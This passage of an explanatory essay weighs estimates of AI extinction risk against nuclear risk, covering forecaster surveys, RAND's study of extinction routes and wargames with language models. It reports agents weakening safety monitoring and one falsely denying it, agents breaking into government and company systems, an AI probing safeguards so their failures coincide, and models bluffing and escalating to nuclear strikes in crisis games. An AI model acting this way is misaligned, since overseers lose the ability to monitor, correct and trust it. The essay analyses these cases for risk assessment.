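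The AI figures were also four years old when the commission published them, and the forecasters had given them before ChatGPT existed. The name "malicious AI" is misleading because the commission's pathways include loss of control over a system that nobody meant to be dangerous, as well as deliberate harms such as engineered plagues and attacks on financial systems. The tournament's question covered extinction caused by AI, however it happened.

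Estimates like these can change as people repeat them. Cribb wrote that experts and forecasters collectively put the extinction risk from AI at 10%, which matches neither the 0.4% nor the 3%. He also called the commission's work the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century, although the commission had adopted a projection made by others. The commission did warn that the forecasters showed "wide divergence" over AI and that its own conclusion about probability was "tenuous".

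### Why AI estimates spread so widely

AI catastrophes have no base rate. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly risk above 3.6%. By the same test, four years of widely used language models without an AI catastrophe, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, rule out only yearly risks above 53%. Even this weak limit assumes that the systems of 2023 and 2030 are equally dangerous, which few people believe.

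There is no physical model of AI risk either. Scientists who disagree about nuclear winter can trace their disagreement to the fuel per square metre and the height of the smoke, and they could measure the fuel in the field. Max Tegmark's proposed "Compton constant" for AI would need inputs of that kind, and nobody has them. The capability–control gap is one attempt to say what they might be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it as the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them, but neither quantity has an agreed unit. Tracking changes in the gap also wouldn't establish whether AI is dangerous, because safeguards might still be more than sufficient as it widens, and a gap that stays the same might already be unsafe.

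A capable AI system might also respond to the defences against it. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. A system that could probe for weaknesses and choose when to act might make the failures coincide, and the risk could approach one in ten. Two analysts who agree on how often each safeguard fails can therefore differ by up to a factor of 100 in their risk estimates if they disagree about whether the system would try to defeat the safeguards. Military opponents also respond to defences, while wildfire smoke and melting ice do not, which is one reason nuclear war is harder to estimate than warming.

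Finally, much of the spread comes from who is surveyed. People who think AI risk is negligible rarely become leaders in AI safety, and the February 2026 survey drew its respondents from a meeting about existential risk. Those respondents also expected faster AI progress than other experts did. They forecast AI that could do more than 90% of all jobs, including manual ones, by 2033. The LEAP experts considered an easier target, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Even so, they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and their median date if that happened was 2050.

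Selection works in the other direction too. Someone who regards extinction as science fiction may ignore a questionnaire about it, but a researcher who depends on AI for a living may prefer not to think about it. In another recent survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked to write down their biggest worry about AI. This is consistent with the 5% median from AI Impacts, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

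The broader panel is not necessarily more accurate. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' median forecast was that the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year would be those that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Since most of the progress they expected over eight months came within weeks, these forecasters should probably give more weight to the rapid scenario and to the higher estimates of risk that go with it.

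### What the incidents of 2026 can show

For most of this debate, nobody had evidence of how capable AI agents behave outside a laboratory, but developers began to publish some in 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, including one in which an agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Later that month, it described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted signs that their targets were real.

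*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out the steps that a sudden AI catastrophe would need. A dangerous process has to cause real effects, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and leave people unable to recover. The incidents are good evidence for the first step and some evidence that monitoring can fail, but they are almost no evidence for the later steps, because people stopped the agents and the damage was small.

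Bayes' rule shows why the incidents haven't brought the two sides together. Suppose everyone agrees that such incidents were certain to occur if AI is going to escape human control, and 50% likely if it isn't. The rule then doubles everyone's odds of escape. A sceptic who started at 1% moves to about 2%, and someone who started at 25% moves to 40%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 24 to 38 percentage points.

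Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its October review, METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on unpublished examples, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

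This is the closest equivalent in AI to an engineer's inspection, and it supports a low estimate for the near future but no estimate for 2035. If the main protection is that models can't yet do enough damage, that protection will disappear as they improve, unless safeguards improve too.

LEAP's question about smaller disasters may provide better evidence within a decade. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies chances of about 31% and 35% by that date. Forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Even in the rapid world, experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at only 5%, so they expect most serious AI accidents to kill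 far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Some thought an early accident would frighten governments into preventing a larger one.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examined how an AI system could kill everyone. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by considering three methods an AI might use: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

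Of the methods considered, nuclear weapons were the least capable of causing human extinction. Even if an AI system could fire every warhead in the world at the targets with the most combustible material, the warheads would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to contaminate all farmland.

Pathogens were more plausible, but a disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, many of them in places it might never reach. The AI system would need to find the survivors or wait for them to die out, and keep itself running with nobody to repair the power stations.

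The third method was the most complete, because no one could escape the heat on a hot enough planet. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, and last for centuries. RAND's scenario needs hundreds of millions of tonnes of them, and factories on that scale would be hard to overlook. The world now emits about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most powerful of these gases. Emitting 300 million tonnes at that rate would take more than 30,000 years. By a rough calculation, that amount would warm the planet by about 5°C, which is still not enough to cause extinction.

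Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that AI would need to meet four conditions to cause human extinction by any of these routes: have extinction as a goal, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and survive without human maintenance. They could neither show that any scenario would definitely work nor rule any out.

The first requirement is open to dispute. As in Hawking's ant comparison, a system pursuing another use for the Earth's surface might not need a goal concerning people. The study also covers only methods that people can describe, and those who fear superintelligence expect that to be inadequate. Their objection is partly fair, but taken to its limit it would make the fear impossible to test.

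RAND's analysis implies that extinction would be hard to cause through a nuclear war started by AI for the same reason as through any other nuclear war, because billions of people live far from the targets. So AI can't be 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war merely because it might start one. Most of the difference in Ord's figures has to come from an AI that keeps attacking people after the first disaster, or from futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. RAND didn't study permanent loss of control, which many of the highest p(doom) figures include.

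### Counting an AI-assisted nuclear war once

Anyone who adds the two risks has to subtract the overlap that Daniel Holz described, nuclear wars that AI helps to start:

P(either) = P(nuclear) + P(AI) − P(both)

Suppose AI and nuclear war each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and both figures include a 1% chance of a nuclear war that AI helped to start. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9%. Adding the two 5% figures from a table gives 10%, because it counts the shared 1% twice.

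Few sources say where they count the overlap between AI risk and nuclear risk. The Global Challenges Foundation's report on the largest risks of 2026 covers AI specifically as a danger in military decision-making and has a separate chapter on weapons of mass destruction. The pathways that Cribb lists from the Lancet Commission don't include a nuclear launch, so the commission presumably counts it as nuclear war. LEAP asked about catastrophes that AI causes "directly", and its members disagreed about what that leaves out. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those forecasters would assign most future nuclear wars to AI, so their estimates for the two risks can't be added.

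The overlap between AI risk and nuclear risk may be large or small, depending on how armed forces use AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still be used for early warning, intelligence and advice, where it could raise or lower the risk. Suppose a better warning system halves the number of serious false alarms, but leaders trust it more and are three times as likely to launch weapons in response to each one. The yearly risk of war by mistake is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that each starts a war, so it rises by half. If leaders were only twice as likely to launch, the risk wouldn't change.

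Any fair assessment also has to consider how well people decide without AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin have argued that human judgement is badly suited to nuclear choices. Feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so the deaths of 200,000 people hardly seem worse than those of 100,000. When saving lives conflicts with national security, people also tend to choose security, because that choice is easier to justify. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the loss of 20,000 American soldiers. An adviser that counted every life equally might do better, and researchers have begun to test whether language models would.

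### Language models in crisis games

Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment in 2024. Eight imaginary countries, each run by a copy of the same language model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn a model could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from negotiating to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and harmless. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was that it had the weapons and might as well use them.

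That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. The experts and the models made similar choices overall, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The models also failed to imitate different kinds of people, since telling a model that its players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

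Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They bluffed, remembered earlier deceptions and reasoned about their own reputations. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but deliberate all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in completely, however badly it was losing.

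The 95% is not the chance that a real crisis would go nuclear with AI involved. Every game began in a severe confrontation, no lives were at stake, and the models had probably learned from decades of strategic writing and fiction in which such games end in missile launches. Real leaders have also kept well below the nuclear threshold in dozens of crises. The finding matters more narrowly, because a president with 20 minutes to decide might ask a system like these for options. All three experiments suggest that its advice could lean towards escalation and change with small details of how an aide typed the question.
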